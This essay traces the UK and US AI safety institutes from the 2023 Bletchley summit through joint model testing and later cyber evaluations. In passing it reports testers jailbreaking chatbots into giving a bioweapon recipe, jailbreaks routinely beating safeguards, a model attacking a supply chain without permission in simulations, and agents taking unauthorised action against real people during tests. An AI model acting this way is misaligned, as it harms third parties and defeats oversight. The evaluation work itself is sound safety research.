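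Britain used the money to hire technical staff. According to its *Fourth progress report*, the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, had more than 30 technical researchers shortly before the Seoul summit of May 2024. By May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees. Most can earn up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the British government, but many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there.

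The United States planned to rely more on outsiders. Raimondo announced a consortium of companies, universities and non-profits, and told her audience that she would "almost certainly be calling on many of you" to join it, Rappler reports. NIST held a workshop for prospective members on 17 November. In remarks prepared for the workshop and published by NIST (2023), the speaker said the consortium would help to build "a new measurement science for trustworthy AI". The consortium was a sensible way for a small agency to get expertise, and NIST had long worked with industry on standards. But its members would include companies whose models the standards would cover, so NIST also needed enough experts of its own to judge their advice.

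The choice of leaders reflected the same difference. Britain kept Ian Hogarth, an early backer of Anthropic who sold his stake after joining the government. The United States chose as its first director Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser whom the US Department of Commerce called "a driving force behind the domestic components" of the executive order.

### Testing models and writing standards

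To find out whether a new chatbot could help someone make anthrax, a government testing institute gets access to the chatbot and tries to make it help. The New York Times watched four British testers do this in 2026. When the chatbot refused their questions, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The institute shares such results with the chatbot's developer, which tries to fix the problem.

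A body that mainly writes standards would try to settle how to run such a test, including which kinds of attack to attempt and for how long, who should judge whether an answer is dangerous, and what a company should report. Its main product would be a document, perhaps with software or a test environment. Companies and independent laboratories would then do most of the testing.

Testing gives quicker answers about particular models. The British team, for example, got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. But a testing team can examine only the models companies let it use, and it needs highly paid specialists to keep up with each new release. A standard takes longer to write, but it can apply to models no government has seen, and regulators can cite it in their rules.

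Standards were also a natural priority for the United States because the executive order required companies to report the results of their red-team tests. Without a common method, one company could report a few hours of casual questioning and another weeks of sustained attacks, and officials would struggle to compare the results. Britain did not require such reports, so it had less immediate use for a standard. To learn what a model could do, it had to test the model itself or rely on the company's claims.

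Neither approach can yet establish that a model is safe. Irving told TIME that testing methods were still too weak to exclude every risk. His institute can find dangers, but if it finds none, it may not have looked hard enough. Weak methods are also a problem for standards, perhaps a worse one, since a poor test does more harm if everyone has to use it. Writing good standards therefore requires people who have tested real models, and in late 2023 the British government had more of them than the US government did.

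This made the two institutes complementary at first. The British could learn which tests worked, and the Americans could turn the best methods into guidance for the companies that built most of the leading models. But their work still overlapped considerably, since the US Department of Commerce wanted its institute to lead "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models", and the British paper called for more standardisation in evaluations. The United States moved further into testing in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give its institute access to models before release.

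Neither institute could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Sifted's *The UK and US are setting up national AI safety institutes* (2023) noted that they would have no direct power to make rules. The British founding paper also said that the institute would not designate any system as "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions, which acknowledged the limits of its tests.

### Britain's hope of becoming the hub

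The Guardian reported that some British officials had hoped other countries would endorse their taskforce as the international hub for testing AI models. This is consistent with what Sunak said publicly at the launch on 2 November, that the institute would "act as a global hub on AI safety". A government insider told the Financial Times that creating an AI safety institute was one of four key results the organisers wanted from the summit, according to The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?*

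Britain got wide support for the institute but not for its claim to be the hub. The UK government published statements from the United States, Singapore, Canada, Japan and Germany, and from all seven companies that had signed the White House commitments in July. None of them called the institute a hub. Singapore agreed to work with Britain on testing tools, and Japan welcomed the initiative. Germany was less enthusiastic, saying it was "interestedly taking notice". Raimondo's word "lockstep" implied that the two institutes had equal standing.

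The US institute was a particular obstacle to British hopes because most of the companies whose models Britain wanted to test were American. TIME wrote that the US institute might be better placed to lead if only one country could get access to the models.

The companies had their own reason to worry about a growing number of institutes. They had resisted giving Britain their model weights partly because other governments might then ask for the same. Ordinary testing access raises a milder version of this problem, because if ten governments each want several weeks with a model, its developer has to delay the release or turn some away. A single hub that shared its results would have spared companies much of this, which gave Britain a decent argument for being that hub, apart from national prestige.

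British officials may already have dropped the idea of a single hub by the time Raimondo spoke. An official involved in the talks told Sifted on 1 November that the British would spend the next day trying to persuade other governments to found national institutes too. Pouget likewise described the British and American institutes as the first two in a planned global network. The British could have wanted a network with a hub, but a government determined to keep testing in London is unlikely to have encouraged others to build their own teams.

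Two European ministers had reservations about the network. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitisation, told Sifted that she would prefer companies to pool their safety work in something closer to the UN's climate science panel. France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called the network "very useful" but did not want it to distract from privacy and copyright.

Much of the press saw the two announcements as a sign of rivalry. Stickings (2023), in *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'*, described the American institute as imitating the British one. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* put Raimondo's announcement under the heading "Stealing Britain's thunder" and called it far from an internationalist move. The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation, new scientific network* cited both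 institutes as evidence that nations were competing to lead the conversation on regulation. Anand Menon included the announcement in his complaint that the Americans had "cut across" the summit.

These judgments rest mostly on the timing, and they fairly describe how the announcement looked. Raimondo could have announced the institute in Washington two weeks later, leaving Sunak with the only one during his summit. But the press coverage is weak evidence of what she intended. Creating a similar institute could also have been a way to support Britain, since a British government that wanted a network of institutes needed other countries to set up their own.

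Britain eventually got part of the role it had wanted. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, the British institute reached agreements in 2026 with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that have let it evaluate frontier models before deployment. The New York Times reports that when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model that April because of its hacking ability, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing.

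### "We will compete as nations"

In an article about American reluctance to let Britain lead, Bloomberg quoted Raimondo telling the summit that "we will compete as nations". Her prepared text instead reads, "Even as nations compete vigorously, we can and must search for global solutions".

Bloomberg may well have quoted her correctly, because she did depart from her prepared text. That text contains neither the line about calling on members of the audience nor "We have to get to work together", which Sandle and Holton of Reuters heard her say after she committed to a partnership with the British institute.

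In both versions, countries compete but must cooperate anyway. "We will compete" sounds more deliberate and plainly includes the United States, while the prepared wording treats competition as a fact about countries in general. Neither version mentions Britain. The prepared text later recalls how "superpowers came together to cooperate" in the nuclear age, and China had sent a vice minister to the summit. Raimondo was probably thinking more of China than of Britain, an ally whose institute she had just welcomed. The quotation shows that she expected competition over AI, but it is poor evidence that she meant to compete with Sunak.

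### Did Washington tell London in advance?

The best evidence that the two governments coordinated is in their public statements. In the speech announcing the American institute, Raimondo committed to "establishing a formal partnership" with the British one. The next day, the British government listed this partnership as already agreed. Claims Journal (2024) reported in April that the two governments had followed through by signing a memorandum on joint testing.

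A British official also told Bloomberg that the United States had informed Britain months earlier of its plan to open an institute, and that the announcement was planned to coincide with the summit. If so, Britain had time to object or adjust, and the United States let Sunak announce his institute first, which makes it less likely that the Americans meant to upstage him. But Bloomberg's wording doesn't make clear whether the British agreed to the timing or merely knew about it.

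One unnamed official's word is weak evidence for such an important claim. The official had an obvious reason to make it, since Britain had just hosted a summit and would not want to seem surprised by its closest ally. The American official who told Bloomberg about close cooperation had a similar motive and did not confirm that Britain had heard months earlier. Neither official gave a date or named anyone who was told, so outsiders have little to check.

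The claim that Britain had some advance notice is still very plausible. Raimondo's text and the White House fact sheet both mentioned cooperation with the British institute, and by the next day Britain had a supportive quotation from her and a partnership to announce. The two governments would have struggled to arrange all this overnight, but they could have done it in the six days after Sunak's speech. The documents therefore do not show that Britain had known for months.

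Two other facts count slightly against months of close planning. The executive order does not name the institute, so the Americans may have decided on a separate institute quite late, or may simply have thought that an order to NIST was enough. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, told Sifted during the summit, "We've all been doing our individual work in silos. That's got to stop now." She was talking about countries in general, but a minister who had spent months planning twin institutes with Washington might not have described the work as siloed.

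Named participants have said little to settle the question. At his closing press conference Sunak called the American institute "a very welcome development" and said that close cooperation "was what we wanted to achieve at this summit". In the remarks Bloomberg quoted, he did not say when he had learned of it. His later comments in The New York Times are about his meeting with the three chief executives and the need for governments to check companies' work. Hogarth told TIME that AI safety would not work if any country tried "to go it alone", which supports the partnership but does not show how it began.

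## What the two governments agreed at Bletchley Park

The partnership between the two institutes was a side agreement. At the summit itself, Britain and the United States joined 26 other countries and the EU in a declaration on AI risks. They also joined a smaller group of governments and companies in a statement on testing frontier models, and backed a scientific report that Britain had proposed. None of these agreements was legally binding.

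### The Bletchley Declaration

The delegations agreed the Bletchley Declaration in advance, as *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit* records, and Britain published it the morning the summit opened. The signatories included Britain, the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) begins with AI's benefits and then turns to its risks in everyday areas such as housing, employment, health and justice. It lists fairness, accountability, bias, privacy, human rights and the danger of deceptive content among the issues that governments need to address. The signatories call all of these "critically important" and affirm the "necessity and urgency" of dealing with them.

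In a longer passage on frontier AI, the signatories express concern about deliberate misuse and about losing control of systems because their behaviour does not match what people intended. They are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier models making disinformation worse. They see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

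The signatories agreed to:

- identify the frontier risks they share and build a common scientific understanding of them;
- develop their own policies on those risks, including ways to evaluate models, tools for testing them and more transparency from developers;
- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety;
- meet again in 2024.

The declaration has no budget, no deadlines apart from the next meeting, and no body to check whether countries keep their promises. It expressly allows them to take different approaches under their own laws. It also includes language to suit different signatories. It mentions classifying risks, as the EU's AI law does, and codes of conduct, which the G7 had just produced, and it praises the "pro-innovation" regulation that Sunak preferred. Signing it did not require Biden to change his executive order or Sunak to plan a bill.

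### Closer to Sunak than to Harris

The declaration covers present-day harms in one paragraph but sets an agenda for work on frontier AI. On bias and privacy, its signatories mostly welcome work already under way in "existing fora and other relevant initiatives". The British government had used a similar argument to justify giving such harms only one of the summit's four discussions of risk. The signatories call action on all the risks urgent, but understanding frontier risks "especially urgent". The declaration treats loss of control, which Harris left out of her speech at the embassy that afternoon, as one of the two main frontier dangers. Its priorities are therefore clearly closer to Sunak's framing of the risks than to hers.

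The declaration still covered most of Harris's concerns. Fortune (2023) described the passage on fairness, bias and privacy as acknowledging, in "broad strokes", worries about AI's immediate impact. Her speech cannot have prompted that passage, because Britain had published the text hours earlier. American negotiators may have asked for it, but so may negotiators from Europe or elsewhere.

An earlier draft, dated 16 October, offers some clues about the negotiations. Britain had sent it to the countries attending, and *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted from it.

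| Draft, 16 October | Declaration, 1 November |
|---|---|
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Harm comes from models' "most dangerous capabilities" | Harm comes from their "most significant capabilities" |
| The "most significant" frontier risks come from misuse or problems of control | "Substantial risks may arise" from them |
| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |

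Britain kept the word "catastrophic", its main aim, but lost the draft's most vivid sentence, in which AI systems try to gain influence. Someone evidently found the draft too alarming or too speculative, and the final wording could describe an ordinary malfunction.

It is not clear who asked for the softer wording. Milligan and Deutsch report what the European Commission wanted, including a process for international cooperation and a text consistent with EU law, but they report no American demands. The Commission also wanted attention to loss of control, so it is not an obvious source of the change. Biden's order covered models that might evade human control, so the United States had no objection in principle to such language either. The softer wording is therefore poor evidence of a dispute between the United States and Britain.

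The argument about priorities continued at the summit. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records "a range of views" on which risks should come first. Some participants suggested that AI's wider effects on society might themselves be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. This resembles Harris's argument, but the summary attributes no views to particular countries.

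### The testing statement

On 2 November Sunak announced what he called a "landmark agreement" to test new models before their release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants:

- **Governments:** Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU.
- **Companies:** Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

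China, India and Brazil had joined the declaration but are not on this list.

The participants agreed that new frontier models should be tested before and after deployment for dangerous capabilities, including those that could threaten national security or significantly harm society. Governments accepted an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders carry out such tests. They planned to invest in their own testers, "depending on their circumstances", and to work towards shared methods and standards. They also planned to share results with other countries where a model would be available, if they could do so safely.

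The agreement was a plan to cooperate, which Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described as non-binding. The statement doesn't specify how much access testers would get, or for how long before a release, and it doesn't require a company to delay a model that fails testing.

British officials described what the companies had agreed to more strongly than the joint statement does. According to the chair's summary, companies agreed to support independent testing of the next version of their models, and those present committed to letting the British institute test models before deployment. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak welcomed their agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has". The companies may well have told him this, but they did not promise it in the joint statement. Britain's practical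 gain was that seven more names joined, in vaguer terms, the three companies that had promised access in June.

The statement made each government responsible for outside tests of models "developed within their countries". Eight of the ten companies listed were American, and the other two were Mistral in France and DeepMind in London. Read literally, the statement gave the United States the leading role in testing most of the world's frontier models, while Britain would lead only the testing of DeepMind's.

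Britain protected its position somewhat. The same passage encourages governments to work with others that have "relevant capabilities", and in November 2023 Britain had the best-staffed government testing team. It also preserves the right of countries where a model is used but not developed to protect their own citizens. But it divides the work by where developers are based, which a British official who hoped to make London the single hub for testing would not have wanted. This wording suited the Americans very well, though they may not have insisted on it, since France and others also had reasons to like it.

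### Bengio's report and the next summits

The countries at the summit, including China, agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on what frontier AI can do and what risks it poses. The report grew out of the expert panel Sunak had proposed at the Royal Society. Britain's technology department commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the writing group, and each country would nominate an expert to an advisory panel. According to the documents Milligan and Deutsch saw, Britain wanted an annual report that would summarise existing research, not produce its own.

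This was probably Britain's clearest success in its bid to lead. A British department chose the chair, who already advised its Frontier AI Taskforce, and Sunak had the support of the United States, China and the UN secretary-general. The report would also address what Donelan called in her opening speech a "very robust" debate about whether, how and when the risks would materialise. A scientific review can narrow that disagreement, but it cannot settle whether a government should spend first on countering biological weapons or biased algorithms, which was closer to what divided Harris and Sunak.

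Plans for regular summits made Bletchley Park look like the first in a series, but Britain had less control over the later ones. It had wanted follow-up meetings every six months. South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France to host the next one in person a year later. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* pointed out that both hosts could now shape the agenda around their own national goals, as Britain had, and that France's AI strategy had long favoured open-source models.

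Delegates also left the hardest questions for those meetings. The chair's summary mentions proposals to turn voluntary commitments into law, let governments test models early in training, and require an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure. Some participants suggested that developers of certain models should have to prove them safe before deployment. Biden had said publicly on 30 October that his order would impose roughly this requirement, but it did not.

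### Who came from Washington

Raimondo represented the United States on the first day and Harris on the second, when she was due to take part in two sessions. Biden did not go, which was consistent with the American promise in June to attend "at a high level". Bloomberg reported that Italy's Giorgia Meloni was the only G7 leader to join Sunak there. France and Germany sent ministers. Biden's absence made the summit less grand, but it is weak evidence about American relations with Britain in particular.

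At Bletchley Park, Harris mostly promoted American policy. According to Newsday's *Harris and Sunak due to discuss cutting-edge AI risks at UK summit* (2023), she said her country's "bold action" should be "inspiring and instructive to other nations". Sunak had presented his institute as the world's first a week earlier, but in his closing speech he shared credit with Harris. He said the testing agreement was possible because of a decision he had taken "along with Vice President Kamala Harris" to establish two institutes.

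At the opening session, Raimondo shared a stage with Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology. Two weeks earlier, on 17 October, her department had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Henshall and Gordon (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, report that Wu told the audience that all nations "have the right to develop and use artificial intelligence technology", an apparent reference to those controls. He also defended the open release of AI models. In her prepared remarks, Raimondo called on every country to keep dangerous AI technologies out of the wrong hands.

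Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security told Henshall and Gordon that anyone who thought the United States and China were coming together was missing the larger picture, because the United States had declared "something close to economic war on China". Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative was more hopeful, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 despite terrible relations. His example shows that rivals can cooperate on a narrow danger, though the Bletchley Declaration required far less of the United States and China than a treaty would.

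There is little public evidence of what the US administration thought about inviting China. The known objections came from British politicians, including the former prime minister Liz Truss. Henshall and Gordon report no American attempt to block the invitation, and Raimondo was willing to appear beside Wu, which suggests that the administration at least tolerated it.

### Was China there on the second day?

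China attended the first day and signed the declaration. Accounts differ on whether it took part in the second day. Reuters reported on 2 November that Chinese representatives were not included in that day's talks. The next day, China's science ministry said that Wu had been present, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. The British government declined to comment on individual countries' participation.

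Both accounts may be partly right, because there was more than one meeting. According to the UK government's programme, Sunak convened a small group of governments, companies and experts that day while Donelan met "international counterparts" to agree next steps. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) did not include China among the governments it expected in Sunak's group. Wu was also missing from the official group photograph, and China did not join the testing statement.

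Wu most likely attended a meeting on Donelan's track, because she was the British minister for science and so his natural counterpart, and Reuters describes the meeting he attended as ministerial. This is an inference, since the UK government's summary of the day's roundtables, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), names the chairs but not the attendees. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) places Wu at the closed "government leaders' meetings", but there is no public confirmation that he was in the room with Sunak and Harris.

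Britain's silence has several possible explanations. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said on the first day that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions of "like-minded countries". Reuters also suggested that Britain wanted to show a united front on testing, and that Wu was too junior for the leaders' events. Whatever the reason, Britain's arrangements allowed China to endorse the general statement of risks while the United States and its partners discussed national security tests without it.

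### A success, but of what kind?

Sunak said the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity". Most observers were kinder to the diplomacy than to the policy.

Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, credited British officials with a major diplomatic breakthrough but conceded that they had come nowhere near solving every problem. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* noted that concrete announcements had not been guaranteed, and that Sunak had some to show alongside the declaration's "warm words". It is fair to judge the summit against that uncertainty, because a meeting on a contested subject with China and the United States attending could easily have ended without a joint text.

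Critics focused mainly on regulation. PBS's *Nations pledge to work together to contain catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* called the declaration an achievement but said it was light on details and had no proposal for regulating AI development. UKTN (2023) considered it a symbolic first step, though it too thought the American and Chinese signatures were notable. ITPro called the summit "hollow" and said the leading countries were still far apart on what to do. Anand Menon warned that the summit could become "a triumph of style over substance" if Britain failed to follow it up, and thought Britain would need to start regulating soon.

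The UK government's closing press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, included one of the sharper criticisms among its supportive quotations. Richard Marles, deputy prime minister of Australia, which had just joined a voluntary statement, said that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

The summit regulated nothing, as its critics said, but Sunak had said beforehand that he was in no rush to regulate. He got the international statement on risks and the expert panel he had asked for the week before, along with wide support for his institute. His claim that the world now had a "shared understanding" of the risks was exaggerated, given the disagreements in his own government's summary. The summit is best seen as the successful start of a process whose value depended on later meetings and, above all, on whether companies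 let governments test their models.

### What Britain could not have had alone

Britain could have held a summit without the American government, because the companies had their own reasons to come and three had already promised Britain access to their models. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 20 American organisations among the 40 from industry, and many would probably have sent someone anyway.

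Without the United States, the declaration would have lacked the country where most frontier models were made. American participation gave the testing statement much of its force, because the government with legal power over most of the developers now accepted that outsiders should test their models. It also made possible the summit's symbolic high point, the appearance of China and the United States on one stage.

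Washington gained a good deal in return and gave up little. It could discuss AI safety with China without having to invite it, and could present its executive order to foreign governments while the order was still new. The agreements it joined required no change to its domestic policy and recognised its responsibility for testing American models. It also signed up to an £80 million programme for responsible AI in Africa with Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and others, one of the few results of the summit with a stated sum of money.

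## How the two institutes worked together after the summit

At Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, Raimondo promised a formal partnership between the American and British institutes. She and Michelle Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding to create it on 1 April 2024. Governments generally use such memoranda to record what they intend to do without creating legal duties.

### The memorandum of April 2024

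The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the memorandum. The two institutes intended to:

- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and procedures;
- carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model;
- do technical research on AI safety together;
- explore exchanges of staff;
- share information about all their activities, as far as national laws and contracts allowed.

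They also planned to work with other governments on international standards for testing.

These promises were modest. The institutes could test a publicly accessible model without a company's permission, and they could have kept the promise to "explore" staff exchanges by holding a few meetings. The exception for contracts could matter a great deal, because a company that showed one institute an unreleased model could forbid it to share the details.

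Britain's AI Security Institute made the agreement sound stronger than the government's summary did. Its *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* says the two sides agreed to "share model access and enable expert talent transfers". The summary doesn't promise shared access, and neither government could easily have promised it, because the companies decided who could use their unreleased models.

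The November disagreements were still faintly visible. In the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, Raimondo said the institutes would work across "the full spectrum of risks", a phrase from Harris's London speech. Two weeks later Donelan told MPs that Britain's institute was conducting the world's first government evaluations of advanced AI (UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024)). But neither minister criticised the other's approach, and both said the memorandum followed through on what they had agreed at Bletchley Park.

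The memorandum makes Raimondo's promise of a partnership look sincere. It is weak evidence for the claim that Washington had told London about the American institute months in advance, because British ministers would have had five months to negotiate the memorandum even if the announcement had surprised them.

### Testing Claude and o1

In the autumn of 2024, the institutes tested two American models before their developers released them, which was harder than the memorandum required. The partnership had by then survived a change of government in Britain, where Sunak lost the July election to Labour.

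The first model was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the institutes tested its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as how well its safeguards held. They then tested the same abilities in OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December, but not its safeguards (NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*). They had access to each model for a limited period and gave the developer their findings before the release.

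The testers asked the models questions, and another model usually graded the answers, with people checking them. They also ran each model as an agent, giving it software tools and a task to complete step by step. To assess the models' abilities in more detail, scientists watched them work. Red-teamers tried to get Claude to answer malicious requests.

Each institute ran its own tests. To test hacking, the American institute used 40 public challenges, while the British one used 47, of which 32 were private. A model is less likely to have seen the answers to private challenges in training. For o1, the American institute also got help from experts at the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security. This probably helped make up for its small budget.

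The table gives each model's score next to the best score among the older or rival models that the institutes tested for comparison.

| Test | Institute | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
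| Improving a machine-learning model | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

(The machine-learning scores measure how much of the best human improvement the model achieved. The others are success rates.)

Neither model was a dramatic advance on these tests. On the American hacking challenges, Claude solved 13 of 40, one fewer than the best comparison model. o1 solved 18, including three on cryptography that none of the others had solved, but the institutes thought it otherwise performed about as well as existing models. The version of o1 they tested had trouble using software tools, so they adapted their own software to help it recover from errors. A version that used tools better might have scored higher.

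Only the American institute published its findings on biology. Claude did significantly worse than human experts on most of the research questions. When the testers gave it specialist biology software, its results improved and sometimes exceeded the experts'. This was probably the most important result for safety, because it suggested that testing a model on its own could understate what a person with the right tools could do with it.

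The safeguard tests were less reassuring. The American testers tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, and most of them worked on Claude. The British testers also used private ones and could routinely get past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

The tests were joint only in a fairly loose sense. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) called them "parallel", which is more accurate, since the institutes described their work as "separate but complementary". The institutes were still far from the shared approach to evaluations set out in the memorandum.

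The scores also show why a shared approach was hard to achieve. The upgraded Claude was one of the comparison models for o1, so the best comparison score in December should have been at least as high as Claude's score in November. But on the machine-learning test, Claude scored 57% in November, and the best comparison score in December was 49%. On the British hacking test, no model scored above 36% in November, but one of the same models scored 46% in December. The testers presumably changed their methods between the two rounds, or the scores varied a lot from run to run. The institutes did warn that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

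A larger group of governments had the same problem that autumn, when they tried out joint testing on Llama 3.1, Meta's freely available model. According to NIST, they found that small differences in how testers set up an experiment could change the results a lot. One example was quantization, which means storing a model's weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper machines. Both institutes took part, so the exercise also fulfilled the memorandum's promise of a joint test on a publicly accessible model.

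The tests of Claude and o1 were limited, but they are the best evidence of practical cooperation between the two governments. British and American staff worked on the same unreleased models in the same weeks and published their results together. The governments did what they had said at Bletchley Park they would do. But the tests came a year later, partly under different ministers, so they cannot show whether Harris wanted to overshadow Sunak in November 2023.

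### The network and San Francisco

The United States took a more prominent role in organising the institutes during 2024. At the Seoul summit in May, which Britain co-hosted, Raimondo announced that the United States would bring together a global network of AI safety institutes. The British government presented the network as an achievement of the Seoul summit and a continuation of what Britain had started at Bletchley Park. Both accounts were reasonable, because Britain had opened the first institute and encouraged others to set up their own, while the United States hosted the network's first meeting, in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November, and became its first chair.

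The British institute was also moving towards San Francisco, where it announced an office in May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. The decision was sensible because the institute needed access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and wanted to hire people who might otherwise work for those companies. But Sunak had wanted Britain to be the home of AI safety, and his institute had to go to California to be near most of the companies whose models it tested, though it kept its headquarters in London.

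Britain had more influence over how other institutes did their work. In the spring of 2024 it released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, including some in the United States. Britain also announced a separate agreement with the French research institute Inria in February 2024, before the American memorandum, and later ones with Canada, Australia and Germany. In May 2026 The New York Times described the British institute as a model for other countries.

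Leadership was divided between the two countries. The United States had the companies and the power to convene the network, while Britain had more testers and supplied some of the tools. Britain did not become the single hub that some of its officials had hoped for in 2023, but it had a larger role than it would have had by only hosting a summit.

The network still exists, but its members have removed "safety" from its name and now call it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The Trump administration has therefore stayed in the network that the Biden administration organised. The members met in Seoul in July 2026 and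 completed their first guide to good practice in evaluation.

### From safety to security

Trump returned to office in January 2025. Three weeks later, an AI summit in Paris, the successor to the meetings at Bletchley Park and Seoul, ended with a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Around 60 countries, including China, signed it, but the United States and Britain did not.

The two governments had different objections to the statement, which suggests that they did not coordinate their decisions. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his Paris speech. British officials said the statement was not clear enough about how global governance would work in practice and did not deal adequately with national security. They may also have wanted to avoid an argument with the new administration, although they denied that the American decision had influenced theirs.

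On 14 February, three days after the summit ended, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He directed CAISI to evaluate both American and foreign systems, giving priority to demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

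In 2023 both institutes planned some work on bias, one of Harris's main concerns, but both governments have since dropped it as a priority. Their definitions of AI safety are probably closer than they were at Bletchley Park, and narrower than the one Sunak's government published then. This convergence followed elections in both countries, so it does not show that Harris and Sunak already agreed in 2023.

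The British institute still has the broader programme of the two. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people among the things the institute tests. The institute has also studied AI-generated child sexual abuse material, fraud, and whether chatbots misinform voters. These are present-day harms, and two of them appeared in both Sunak's speech and the new security agenda. In April 2026 the institute published tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In September it found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

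The testing has its own risks. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations. It has since changed the security of its test systems.

CAISI tests American companies' models under voluntary agreements and also compares American and Chinese AI. In late 2025 it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. NIST reported that the model lagged behind the leading American ones. A mathematics score is more useful for judging who is ahead than for deciding whether a model is dangerous. Comparing the two countries' models is a much more openly competitive purpose than the one Raimondo gave the institute in 2023, though the competitor is China rather than the UK.

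### Joint work under Trump

The institutes kept working together after they changed their names. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. The AI Security Institute said in September 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI had given the testers private tools and details of their safeguards, and that the results showed the value of the UK–US partnership. The institute depends on this partnership and so was likely to praise it, but Anthropic's account supports the claim that the two institutes worked together.

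The clearest recent example is the institutes' July 2026 evaluation of another Moonshot model, Kimi K3. Moonshot released it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, after which anyone could run it. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

They gave Kimi K3 two main tests. One was a set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to exploit known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best openly available model for hacking the month before. But it never got the target to run whatever code the attacker wants, which is the most serious result. The most capable models did this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

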